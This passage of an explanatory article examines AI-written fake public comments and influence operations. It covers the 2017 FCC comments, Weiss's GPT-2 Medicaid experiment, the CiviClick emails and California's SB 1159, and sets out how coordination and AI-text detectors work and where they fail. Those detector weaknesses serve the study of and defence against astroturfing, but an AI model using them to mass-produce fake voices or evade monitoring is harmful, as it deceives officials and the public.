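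The bias also depends on where investigators work. OpenAI and Anthropic can stop an operation before it reaches an audience, while a social media platform is more likely to notice a network once it has grown. Neither AI company can monitor agents that run on downloaded models, like those in the *Times* report, so their case studies may underrepresent the most autonomous operations.

The operations that get detected aren't always the failures. A campaign that reaches millions of people attracts journalists and researchers, so hidden operations probably include a great many that nobody read, along with some effective ones.

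Operators' own figures, by contrast, tend to be too high. The company behind High Five used ChatGPT to write statistical analyses of its campaign and sales pitches for it, so it had the same reason to exaggerate as the sellers of the Malaysian platform. Staff who report to a government may exaggerate too, because admitting that a page has no followers could hurt their performance reviews.

Public alarm may reinforce this. On a Lawfare podcast, the strategic studies scholar Thomas Rid described a "weird constructivist feedback loop" arising from collective fear of influence operations. Investigators who call a campaign dangerous can end up advertising the contractor who ran it. Companies that sell detection also gain from alarm, so Graphika's finding of limited reach is somewhat more credible for going against that interest.

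However, operators don't always exaggerate. Sellek said that IntelEye's agents had not been very successful, but he was denying that the firm had run an influence campaign, and a failed experiment sounds more innocent than a successful one. He might have described the same thousand accounts quite differently to a client.

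## When officials count comments and letters

An operator can skip the public and send messages straight to an official who will count them. Twenty thousand emails to one agency don't spread between online communities, but they might change a policy, which would put them in the highest category of the Breakout Scale. Agencies invite comments on proposed rules, legislators' offices receive letters from constituents, and journalists report that thousands of people have objected to something online. In each case, people who never read the messages can still learn how many there were. The Chinese network that wrote comments against a Taiwanese game, then an article about the backlash, was trying to turn its own comments into news. People who write to an official don't normally answer one another, so a fake crowd used this way mostly exaggerates a movement's size rather than faking its internal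 debate.

Suppose the county asks for letters about the hospital plan and receives 300 in favor. A hundred are signed with the names of invented people. Another hundred carry the names of real residents who never agreed to send anything, some of whom may want to keep the old hospitals. The last hundred come from residents who support the plan and asked a chatbot to write their opinion for them. Only these last hundred letters were sent by real supporters, though a language model may have written all 300.

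Comments falsify the count when they come from invented people or use real people's names without their consent. Letters that software writes for willing senders don't distort the count, though they can look like more work than they were. A tool that detects AI-written text can't tell these three cases apart, so an official who discarded everything it flagged would also discard letters from real supporters.

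### The net neutrality comments of 2017

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules. The rules stopped internet providers from slowing or blocking websites, or charging companies more for faster delivery. The commission received about 22 million public comments. In 2021, after an investigation, the New York Attorney General, Letitia James, reported that nearly 18 million were fake.

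Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments* divides the total into 8.5 million comments that impersonated real people and 9.3 million from fictional identities. The impersonations came from a campaign for repeal. According to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021), Broadband for America, a coalition of internet providers and trade groups, spent $4.2 million on the campaign. The coalition hired companies to recruit willing commenters with prizes such as gift cards, but they made up comments and attached real consumers' names.

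The campaign against net neutrality paid about 49 cents per fake comment, more than Burkhard earned for each one he typed by hand on Savushkina Street. The money was supposed to buy people's consent, but the campaign's contractors faked it. On the other side, a 19-year-old college student submitted 7.7 million comments supporting net neutrality under made-up names, so he didn't need anyone's consent.

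According to Law&Crime, investigators did not find that the broadband companies knew about the fraud or broke New York law, but they said the companies' conduct raised "serious concerns". Three of the contractors agreed to pay $4.4 million. The investigation also found about 500,000 fake letters to Congress.

The campaign's organisers cared about the number of comments. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, reports that they wanted to provide "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal, and Law&Crime describes an industry email expressing hope that the commission's chairman would cite the "large number of comments". The commission had already proposed the repeal when the comments came in, so it needed justification more than persuasion. It is therefore hard to argue that the fake comments decided the vote, which went 3–2 for repeal in December 2017.

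Many of the fakes came from templates. Weiss, in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, analyzes one sentence from a campaign that produced 1.3 million comments. Software could fill each of the sentence's eight parts with one of three similar phrases, such as "I strongly", "I want to" or "I'd like to" at the start. This gives 3⁸, or 6,561, versions. Two such sentences give about 43 million combinations, enough to make every comment the commission received unique.

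Every comment could be different, but the same phrases appeared in the same places, so researchers could reconstruct the template. Schneier writes in *Artificial Personas and Public Discourse* that the comments "didn't stand up to even cursory scrutiny". Some fakes were even easier to spot, including at least ten submitted under the name of Elvis Presley, who died in 1977.

Repeated text is a clue to fraud, but treating every repeated comment as fake overcounts the fakes. Weiss, writing before the investigation had finished, cites analyses that attributed more than 21 million comments to search-and-replace methods and found only about 800,000 that were probably unique and authentic. About 4 million comments were not fake, according to the Attorney General's figures. Many of the 3 million or so comments that make up the difference may have come from real people who sent an advocacy group's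 standard letter.

The early analyses could also be wrong about which side the fake comments supported. Weiss estimated that about 5 million comments supported net neutrality, fewer than the student alone submitted. By some estimates, more than 99% of the unique comments opposed the repeal. Unique comments are better evidence of real opinion than the raw total, but people who write their own comments to a regulator are an unusual group, so their views can't be taken as the country's.

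### Letters from early language models

Weiss, then a student at Harvard, wanted to know what would happen if fake comments had no template. In October 2019 he chose a federal consultation on Idaho's plan to change Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. He trained a small version of GPT-2, a language model released that year, on 18,896 comments about similar plans in 17 other states. He replaced the names of those states and their governors with those of Idaho and its governor.

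The model produced 179,034 comments. Weiss read 2,082 of them and kept 1,001 that were coherent and relevant. An old laptop submitted them over four days. The website accepted 897 from one internet address before it blocked the laptop, and Weiss sent the rest through addresses in Seattle and Frankfurt. His comments made up 55% of the 1,810 that the consultation received. He then told the agency which ones were his and withdrew them.

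Most of the comments opposed the plan, though Weiss hadn't chosen a position, because most comments in the training data had opposed similar plans. Many gave detailed reasons, and some included a made-up personal history, such as 35 years as a social worker.

Weiss then paid people online to sort comments into human and machine-written. Of the 198 who finished the survey, 108 passed a preliminary test on obvious cases. In the main test, those 108 classified 49.6% of comments correctly, no better than guessing. But they saw the machine-written comments one at a time, mixed with human ones. An official with the whole batch would have had more evidence, including the 897 submissions from a single address and repeated wording, since two of the comments Weiss prints as examples open with the same sentence.

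Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University tried the same thing on state legislators in 2020. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, including gun control, policing and taxes, and GPT-3, the successor to Weiss's model, wrote similar ones. Kreps and Kriner reported for Brookings that they sent 32,398 emails to roughly 7,200 legislators and compared the reply rates for the students' letters and the model's.

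The model's letters got replies only about two percentage points less often than the human-written ones. Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* concludes that the legislators couldn't tell the two apart, but nobody asked them who they thought had written the emails. An office might send a stock reply to a letter it finds odd, or ignore one it believes. Each legislator also received only four or five emails, so the experiment tested the credibility of single letters and didn't show whether a large number of them would make an opinion look popular.

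Both experiments are now mainly of historical interest. Current models write far better letters than GPT-2 or GPT-3 did, and an operator no longer needs to throw away half of them. Officials have also had several years to become suspicious.

### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted 7–5 against rules that would have charged fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters to encourage a switch to electric ones. Before the vote, the district received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, compared with the handful that an item on the board's agenda usually gets.

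In February 2026 the *Los Angeles Times* traced the emails to CiviClick, a Washington company that calls itself an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the Southern California Gas Company, a public opponent of the rules. He did not answer questions about who had paid for the campaign. Government Technology reprinted the story as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

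The district's staff had their own doubts. One email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own staff had written. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that several messages came from a single CiviClick address but carried different people's names. The shared address could be innocent, since a company that sends messages for its users might send them all from one address.

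Staff then contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Five replied. Two said they had sent a letter, and three knew nothing about one.

Three denials among five replies are weak evidence about the other emails. If everyone who failed to reply had really written in, 3 of the 172 sampled emails would be false, which suggests about 350 of the full 20,000. If none of them had, 170 of the 172 would be false, which suggests nearly all the emails were. It's also hard to guess whether people whose names had been misused were more or less likely to reply. They might have been keener to answer, or they might have taken a message about a letter they never wrote for spam. The district said it could not draw a definitive conclusion about the whole batch.

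CiviClick did not respond to the newspaper before the first story. Its chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, later denied that the company had used AI in this campaign but confirmed that it offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. He had earlier told a trade magazine that CiviClick contacted more than half a million people from its database of advocates. By his account, roughly one message arrived for every 25 people contacted, and the senders were real and willing, though the three denials show that this can't be true of every email.

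No one has therefore proved that AI wrote the emails or established how many were sent without consent, though public discussion has often treated both as settled. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis of a California bill, quotes the bill's author as saying that AI generated at least 20,000 comments. In the same document, a coalition of local governments says that "many" of the supposed senders had denied involvement, when only three had done so. People can evidently exaggerate the number of fakes too, treating a few confirmed cases as if they were 20,000.

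The emails' effect on the vote is also uncertain. Agency insiders told the *Times* that the emails almost certainly influenced it, and Klink, advertising his own work in a sponsored article, said CiviClick "made the ultimate difference". By his count, almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups also opposed the rules. A federal prosecutor had warned the board to expect a legal challenge, and about 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about costs. Two members changing their votes would have reversed the result, so any of these pressures, including the emails, could have mattered.

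Similar complaints came from the San Francisco Bay Area, where ten people said they had never sent the emails an air regulator received in their names. The emails came from a campaign run on a platform called Speak4. In North Carolina, two county commissioners answered emails supporting a gas pipeline, and the constituents didn't know what the commissioners were referring to. CiviClick had worked on the pipeline campaign too.

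In March 2026, California lawmakers asked the state's attorney general to investigate the campaigns. Senator Ben Allen, one of the lawmakers, was more careful than much of the coverage. In Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026), he calls it an abuse of the process "if automated systems were used" to write false comments in constituents' names, but doesn't say they were. The Sierra Club had campaigned for the rules and wants the board to reconsider them.

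### A law about who is speaking

The cases look different once the senders are separated:

| Case | Invented people | Real names without consent | Willing senders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net neutrality, 2017 | 9.3 million | 8.5 million | About 4 million at most |
| Southern California, 2025 | None reported | Three of the five who replied | Two of the five who replied |
| Bay Area, 2025 | None reported | At least ten | Unknown |
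| Objector, Britain | None reported | None reported | The service's intended users |

Objector is a British service that helps people oppose building plans near their homes. It scans a planning application, ranks the possible grounds for objection, and writes letters and speeches. A couple in Kent built it after spending hundreds of hours fighting a plan to turn a nearby building into a mosque. Experts warned that it could bring the planning system to a halt. That would be a serious burden, but officials' count of objectors would still be accurate if each one were a neighbor who opposed the plan.

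The bill that the California committee analyzed became law on September 30, 2026, and makes nearly the same distinction. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), forbids anyone to knowingly use AI "to falsely represent that a natural person" had contacted a government agency. People may still use AI for their own comments if they don't send many more than an ordinary person would. The committee added both provisions in June. Before that, the bill mainly stated that AI systems are not "persons" under the state's laws on public meetings and records, and the committee's staff pointed out that no agency treated them as persons.

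The final version passed 74–0 in the Assembly and 37–0 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). The ban applies only to fakes made with AI, which the law defines as a system that infers from its input how to generate output. The word-swapping software of 2017 probably wouldn't count as AI. If Clevinger is right that CiviClick used no AI, the ban wouldn't have covered the Southern California emails either, even those sent in the names of people who knew nothing about them. Other laws against fraud or impersonation might cover those emails.

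Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill for a different reason. Californians can comment at local meetings anonymously or under an alias, so officials may have to intrude on a commenter's privacy to find out whether a comment came from a person. The groups also feared that an agency could dismiss an inconvenient critic as an AI.

### Comments are not votes

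In principle, a false count shouldn't matter to a federal agency. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency that proposes a rule has to let the public comment, consider the relevant comments and explain its final decision in light of them. It doesn't have to do what most commenters ask, and a point requires the same response whether it appears in one letter or a million. The agency may also disregard duplicates and comments that are clearly under a fake name.

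This is close to how a careful reader would treat voices that may share a source, and it also suits the purpose of a consultation. A 1941 government report that helped shape the act said that an agency's knowledge "is rarely complete" and that it needs to hear the conflicting views of the people a rule will affect. By that reasoning, the range of positions matters more than the number of people behind each. If the county handled the hospital plan this way, one good letter for keeping the old hospitals would put the missing position on the record, no matter what the forty supporters had written.

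In practice, officials depart from this, though nobody has measured by how much. The $4.2 million that Broadband for America spent suggests that professional lobbyists expected the number of comments to matter even at a federal agency. The South Coast district is a regional body whose elected and appointed members vote on its decisions. They can reasonably ask whether the public will tolerate a rule, and twenty thousand emails seem to answer that question. Part of a legislator's job is to weigh how many constituents care about an issue. Large numbers influence officials partly through social proof, but officials also treat a letter as a sign of effort.

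Christopher Cabaldon, the state senator who wrote California's new law, argues in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* that public consultation relies on commenting taking some effort. If AI removes that effort, he says, officials can't tell what people really care about. This problem remains even when every sender is real, because a thousand residents who each clicked a button may care less about hospitals than fifty who each spent an evening writing. Form letters had already weakened the signal, but officials could recognize them by their shared wording and discount them. Officials lose that cue when a model words each letter differently.

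Answering the substance of comments also protects an agency less well against invented experiences. Officials can judge an argument about infection control on its reasoning, whoever sends it, but a story about nine hours in a waiting room is evidence only if it happened. Such evidence could have legal weight in the Medicaid consultation that Weiss chose. The agency has to reject a plan that doesn't serve the program's aims, and courts had already blocked similar plans in three states where officials hadn't properly considered comments about the harm. Weiss's invented social worker alone could have added false testimony to that record.

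Officials who trust comments less because some are fake will also discount the real ones. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club told *Planning* that each AI comment makes all comments less credible, and that the safeguards agencies add will discourage people from taking part. The South Coast district is considering one such safeguard, a check that a human is behind every submission. It would be better at catching a bot like Weiss's than at catching a company employee who enters a real resident's name.

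## Telling a fake crowd from a real movement

A company that supplies a language model can sometimes watch an operator order forty comments in forty voices. Everyone else has to work from the traces that the accounts leave. Investigators look at five kinds of evidence, but real supporters can leave similar traces:

| Evidence | What suggests a single operator | How real supporters can look the same |
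|---|---|---|
| Wording | Copied sentences, a shared template or signs of AI writing | They send a group's standard letter or write with a chatbot |
| Timing | Accounts that repeatedly act within minutes of one another | They react to the same news or the same reminder |
| Account creation | Many accounts opened in the same few weeks | A local controversy brings new people to the site |
| Shared infrastructure | Common login addresses, devices or software | They work in one office or use the same campaign service |
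| Spread of opinions | A much narrower range than in comparable movements | They joined because they agree |

Usually only the platforms can see login addresses and devices. Journalists, researchers and readers mostly have the posts themselves.

### Why wording is losing value

Copied text still exposes some campaigns. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) found coordinated accounts relying on pasted messages and concentrated reposting at the start of the war. Software that checks for signs of AI writing is less reliable.

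In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) generated 505,159 posts on 11 controversial topics, including abortion and Brexit, and tested whether detectors could tell AI-written posts from real tweets. A detector trained on GPT-4o's posts classified 99.9% of a mixed set correctly. After the researchers trained GPT-4o further on real tweets, a detector trained on the new output was only 71.6% accurate, where guessing would have scored 50%.

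Even that figure is higher than an investigator should expect, because investigators rarely have labelled examples from the operator's own model. Without them, no ready-made detector scored above 61% on posts from the retrained models. Human readers were right 54% of the time about posts from the retrained GPT-4o, compared with 61% for the ordinary version. The study covered only short English posts, and detectors may do better on longer ones.

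Whole discussions can pass as human too. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), models with only basic instructions wrote convincing Reddit conversations. Some readers remarked that the AI conversations were polite, free of profanity and too agreeable. These clues might expose a clumsily staged debate, but plenty of real groups are polite and agree with one another.

### Evidence of a common operator

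Evidence that one operator controls many supposedly independent accounts is stronger than evidence that AI wrote their posts, because the shared control is what makes the crowd fake. Even a perfect detector of AI text would flag real residents who use a chatbot and miss paid commenters who type their own posts. Dawkins and colleagues point out that AI helps people who aren't fluent in a language to write clearly, and that detectors may wrongly flag some groups more than others.

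OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) shows how investigators can find such evidence without relying on the text. OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts, likely run from China, that produced posts attacking American tariffs and technology policy. It then linked the X accounts that published these posts to a second group, whose members falsely complained that someone had exposed their ChatGPT data. None of the second group's posts appeared to come from OpenAI's models.

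The accounts' behavior linked the two groups. The second group repeatedly amplified the first, and members of both quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours. All the accounts that quoted it were created in late 2025, had few or no followers and had posted very little. X appears to have suspended them all independently of OpenAI's investigation. No single clue proves a common operator, and OpenAI says only that the accounts were likely part of one operation. OpenAI was itself the target of the complaints, so X's apparently separate decision is useful support for OpenAI's assessment.

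An account's history can also help. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) treats changes in an account's behavior as a possible sign of manipulation. The hijacked account in VAGue Focus, which changed its name and came back after almost a decade of silence, would be an obvious one to check.

### Detectors and known campaigns

Researchers can seldom measure a detector's accuracy on real data, because they don't know for certain which accounts are fake. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) solved this in *TeleTwin* by adding invented campaigns to a copy of real data. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the conflicts between Israel, Gaza and Iran. They then added groups of 5 to 20 AI-written channels, which mixed ordinary comments on the news with a campaign's message. They never posted the AI-written messages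 on Telegram.

Three of the five detectors looked for identical text, shared links and synchronized posting, respectively. Each did very well on campaigns with its pattern and about as well as guessing on the others. A fourth compared the words in different channels' posts and had mixed results. The fifth compared the meaning of posts, even between English and Russian, and detected every busy campaign almost perfectly. When set to catch 80% of the fake channels, it wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of the real ones.

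It was much less useful against quiet campaigns. Given one fake channel and one real one, it still ranked the fake as more suspicious 87% to 94% of the time. But an analyst who reviewed the ten channels it ranked most suspicious would have found at most one fake. Real channels outnumbered fakes by almost twenty to one, so the few real ones that happened to resemble one another filled the top of the list.

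The errors also fell unevenly across political groups. When set to catch 80% of the fakes in the hardest campaign, the detector wrongly flagged 17% of the real channels, including 27% of those aligned with Iran, 2% of the Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. During the Iran–Israel war, the detector that compared words instead flagged 62.5% of the Israeli channels, but there were only eight of them, so the exact percentages mean little. Channels that repeated the same news agencies or one another were most likely to be wrongly flagged.

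Antonakaki and Ioannidis also ran campaigns inside a fully simulated version of Telegram. Some ordinary channels began to restate a campaign's message, and the detectors then flagged some of those channels as part of it. A campaign that wins real supporters may therefore make them look fake. The danger is greater in the simulation than on the real Telegram, because one model wrote all the channels and they were about 40 times as similar to one another as real channels are. But real crowds may also become harder to tell from fake ones as more people write with AI.

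Every campaign in the study pushed a single message, so the results apply to crowds that make a movement look large. They don't show whether the detectors would find personas that argue with one another.

### Statistically unlikely agreement

Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms continuously scan for coordination that would be statistically unlikely among independent people and let the public audit the results. They see an advantage in judging how accounts behave, because nobody has to decide which posts are true.

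Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, tested a version of this idea. Their method takes two accounts that have acted on the same thing, such as reposting the same message, and measures the average gap between their actions. It then shuffles the times 100 times, following a rule for how independent people behave. The probability p is roughly the share of shuffled versions with a gap at least as short as the real one. After combining the evidence from everything the two accounts both acted on, the method gives the pair a score:

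score = −ln p − 1

Independent pairs average 0, and the score rises as coincidence becomes a less likely explanation. For a small group of k accounts among n, the theory predicts that a practical test can detect the group when its pairs' average score exceeds:

√n / (k − 1)

The threshold for forty personas is about 0.8 among 1,000 accounts (a typical p of 0.16) and about 2.6 among 10,000 accounts (a typical p of 0.03). The same personas have to behave much more suspiciously to stand out on a large platform than in a local forum. The formula is an approximation for large populations and assumes that the pairs' scores are independent.

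The researchers tested the method on 26 known operations using the F1 score, which combines the share of an operation's accounts that the method finds with the share of flagged accounts that belong to the operation. A perfect score is 1. The method's best median F1 was 0.62, for accounts that reposted the same messages, while the best of 20 earlier methods had reached 0.39. But the researchers gave the method the number of the operation's accounts to look for, which an investigator wouldn't know. Ding and Han (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Coordination Detection for Social Media*, report an F1 of 0.873. The scores come from different tests, so they don't show which method is better.

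A more serious problem is that suspicious clusters turn up almost everywhere, so finding one is not by itself evidence of an operation. Under one definition of chance, detection was theoretically impossible in ten of the cases. The method still found a significantly dense cluster in all ten, but none matched the real operation better than a random selection of accounts would have.

The results also depend on what counts as chance. If the shuffling rule allows for many people reacting at once to a viral post, much of the real coordination also gets treated as chance. Looser rules recovered the known operations better but made ordinary users look coordinated too. Between 36% and 84% of cases counted as easy to detect under the theory, depending on the rule.

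Comparing suspect accounts with ordinary ones can overturn a finding. Earlier research suggested that different governments' influence operations coordinated with one another. *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (Iannucci et al., 2025) added ordinary accounts to the comparison and found no statistical evidence of such coordination.

Real movements also coordinate. Activists agree to post at the same hour, and a union may send every member the same link. According to *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025), researchers have been good at detecting coordination but have had only limited success in telling authentic coordination from inauthentic. A low effective number of positions doesn't settle the question either, since real supporters also agree with each other. Unlikely agreement is a good reason to investigate a crowd, but calling it fake requires evidence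 about who runs the accounts.

### What a positive test means

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 campaigns are fake, and that a test catches 90% of the fake ones and wrongly flags 10% of the real ones:

| | Fake | Real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 116 flagged campaigns, or about 16%, are fake. The test correctly classifies 90% of fake campaigns and 90% of real ones, but real campaigns are so much more common that it flags more than five of them for every fake one. A negative result is more reliable, since only 2 of the 884 campaigns the test clears are fake.

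The share of flagged campaigns that are fake depends on which campaigns investigators test. If they apply the same test only to campaigns that already look suspicious, and half of those are fake, 90% of the flagged campaigns will be fake.

A second test can also help. If it is equally accurate and its errors are unrelated to the first test's, it will flag about 16 of the 18 fake campaigns and 10 of the 98 real ones that the first test flagged, so about 62% of the campaigns flagged by both will be fake. But two tests that react to shared talking points will tend to make the same mistakes. It is better to combine a test of wording with a test of login records, because a union's standard letter would trigger the wording test but normally not the login test.

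### Fake voices in a real movement

Even a correct finding of fake accounts can mislead people about the movement around them. OpenAI's June 2026 report also described a campaign it called "Data Center Bandwagon". The operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. They asked ChatGPT, in Chinese, for English comments and images claiming that AI data centers were raising ordinary Americans' electricity bills. Accounts that were probably fake posted this material on X with links to genuine news stories about electricity prices.

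In a work report on Facebook, the operators said they used interactions between accounts to spread their message while looking organic. That would make support seem larger than it was. OpenAI doesn't mention any plan for the accounts to disagree with each other.

*Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, November 2026) reports that American voters sided against data centers that month in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures. Personas that inflate a comment count can't vote, though they might have persuaded some people who can. But OpenAI found no sign that the campaign had spread beyond its own accounts, so the campaign is very unlikely to explain the results. The results show real opposition in the places that voted, but they don't measure opinion elsewhere.

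OpenAI needs data centers, so it benefits if opposition to them looks foreign. In its report, though, OpenAI calls the debate legitimate and says that the operators exploited existing concerns. Someone who sees only a headline about Chinese accounts may still conclude that the movement is fake. Schroeder and colleagues warn that some operators may even welcome exposure, because it can cause as much confusion as a successful deception. An investigator can limit this damage by estimating what share of the voices were fake and how much support remains without them.

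### Real people mistaken for bots

Between October 7 and 11, 2026, Ukrainian drones struck three data centers belonging to the Russian technology company Yandex. Posts on X soon claimed that Russian-run accounts among supporters of the German party AfD, Donald Trump's MAGA movement and the British party Reform UK had gone quiet. Six of the posts drew 6.3 million views in total. They made real movements look smaller than they are, which is the opposite of what a synthetic crowd does.

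Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations*, published that month, traced the most widely cited chart to Cloudflare, a web infrastructure company. The chart showed automated traffic from Yandex's network on October 11 at 0.4% of its recent high. Most of that traffic comes from the software that indexes web pages for Yandex's search engine, so the chart didn't measure social media accounts. One popular version added the Reform UK logo, although the chart contained no data about the party.

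Graphika then counted posts in communities around the AfD. On Sunday, October 11, 1,022 accounts published 40,365 posts, down from 42,040 posts by 1,037 accounts a week earlier. That is a 4% drop, while Sunday totals had changed by as much as 38% from one week to the next over the previous 11 weeks. A Czech member of the European Parliament had shared a chart with a 56% fall around the AfD, but the chart had no platform or source on it. The French newspaper *Le Parisien* repeated the claim.

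Holnburger (2026), in *Sand im Getriebe der Desinfomaschine?*, also found the viral charts misleading but thought the attack might still have consequences. The monitoring company LetsData found that Russia-linked bot networks followed the same weekly pattern before and after the drone strikes, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Russia-linked bot networks kept their weekly rhythm after drone strikes*. These checks refute the claim that the accounts went silent, but they don't prove that the political communities contain no fake accounts, because an operator's accounts might never have depended on Yandex.

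Experts quoted by Combs (2026), in *Russian bots and influence operations 'weren't disrupted by Ukraine strikes'*, said people had started to see what they wanted to see in the data. Similarly, Democrats and Republicans are both more likely to attribute a post to a bot when they disagree with it. *Not our kind of crowd!*, which includes a survey of 452 Twitter users, found that partisanship distorted people's ideas about bots and their ability to identify them. People can also be too trusting of their own side. In *Asymmetrical perceptions of partisan political bots* (2020), an experiment with 656 people, Republicans were more likely to mistake conservative bots for humans.

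Public suspicion still has some value. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (Elmas, 2026) analyzed more than a million checks that people ran on Twitter accounts between 2020 and 2023 using Botometer, a public tool that estimates whether an account is automated. The typical account they checked was almost four years old, about twice the age of a typical active account, so people evidently didn't suspect only brand-new profiles.

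Accounts that many people checked had higher bot scores and were more likely to be suspended later. The suspensions are better evidence than the scores that the suspicion was justified, because the scores came from the same tool people used for the checks. Checking an account privately is different from publicly calling it a bot, and Elmas cites *You are a Bot!* (2023) for evidence that Twitter users increasingly made such accusations to discredit and dehumanize others in political arguments.

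### Remedies and their objections

Advance warnings to readers gave little lasting protection in experiments, so other proposals deal with the accounts and their operators.

A proof-of-personhood credential would let people show a website that they are human without giving their names. An issuer would check each applicant once, and each site could allow one account per credential. Someone running forty hospital personas would need credentials from forty people. The main objection is that this could shut real people out. Schroeder and colleagues note that millions of people online lack identification, that biometric checks threaten privacy, and that dissidents need anonymity. They suggest letting verified people post anonymously, with periodic checks for hijacked accounts.

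A credential also proves only that its holder is a real person, not that the person is speaking independently. Everyone in Burkhard's department could have obtained one, and his team needed only three people to stage an argument. Credentials would therefore be better at limiting a crowd's apparent size than at preventing staged debate.

Country labels, which X introduced in November 2025, are a simpler check. They show where X believes an account is based, so they could expose a supposed Arizona Republican who posts from another continent. But location is weak evidence of who controls an account. Emigrants and travelers have honest reasons to discuss politics from abroad. Operators can also disguise their location with VPNs, which those behind Data Center Bandwagon used to reach ChatGPT. And even a correct label would not expose a domestic operation like the Kenyan tweets.

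Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and to mark AI-generated content in a form that software can detect. Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Enforcement began on August 2, 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The EU has postponed most of the act's rules for high-risk systems until December 2027, but Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that the transparency rules kept their August date.

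California's bot law, in force since July 2019, is narrower. It bans people from using a bot to deceive others about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election. It defines a bot as an account whose activity is entirely or almost entirely automated, so it might not cover a persona whose AI-written posts a worker selects and publishes. A campaign about a county's hospital plan might also fall outside the law, because the county isn't holding an election.

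The main objection to both laws is that only honest people will comply, since covert operators already lie about who they are. The laws still give authorities grounds to act against operators they can identify and reach. But when a comment is labeled as AI-written, readers still can't tell whether a real resident holds the opinion, and they might discount a real supporter who used a chatbot.

Shared monitoring would help distinguish fake crowds from real movements by combining evidence that different organizations hold. An AI company may see the requests to generate comments, while a platform sees the logins and a local journalist knows whether a nurse who supposedly posted one exists. Schroeder and colleagues propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, civil-society groups and international bodies that would agree on standards of evidence and publish verified reports.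 They also want platforms to give independent researchers access to data, disclose when they flag accounts, and provide a way to correct mistakes.

The main objection is that such a network would collect information about real people's political activity, and its errors would spread more widely than a single platform's. If members shared every flag from the example of 1,000 campaigns, they would circulate 98 false accusations along with 18 correct ones. Governments could also use the findings selectively against their critics. Schroeder and colleagues would limit the network to narrowly defined data, collected in a way that protects privacy, and have it verify incidents before publishing them. But verification takes time, and a report on the forty replies would come too late if the county had already closed the hospitals.
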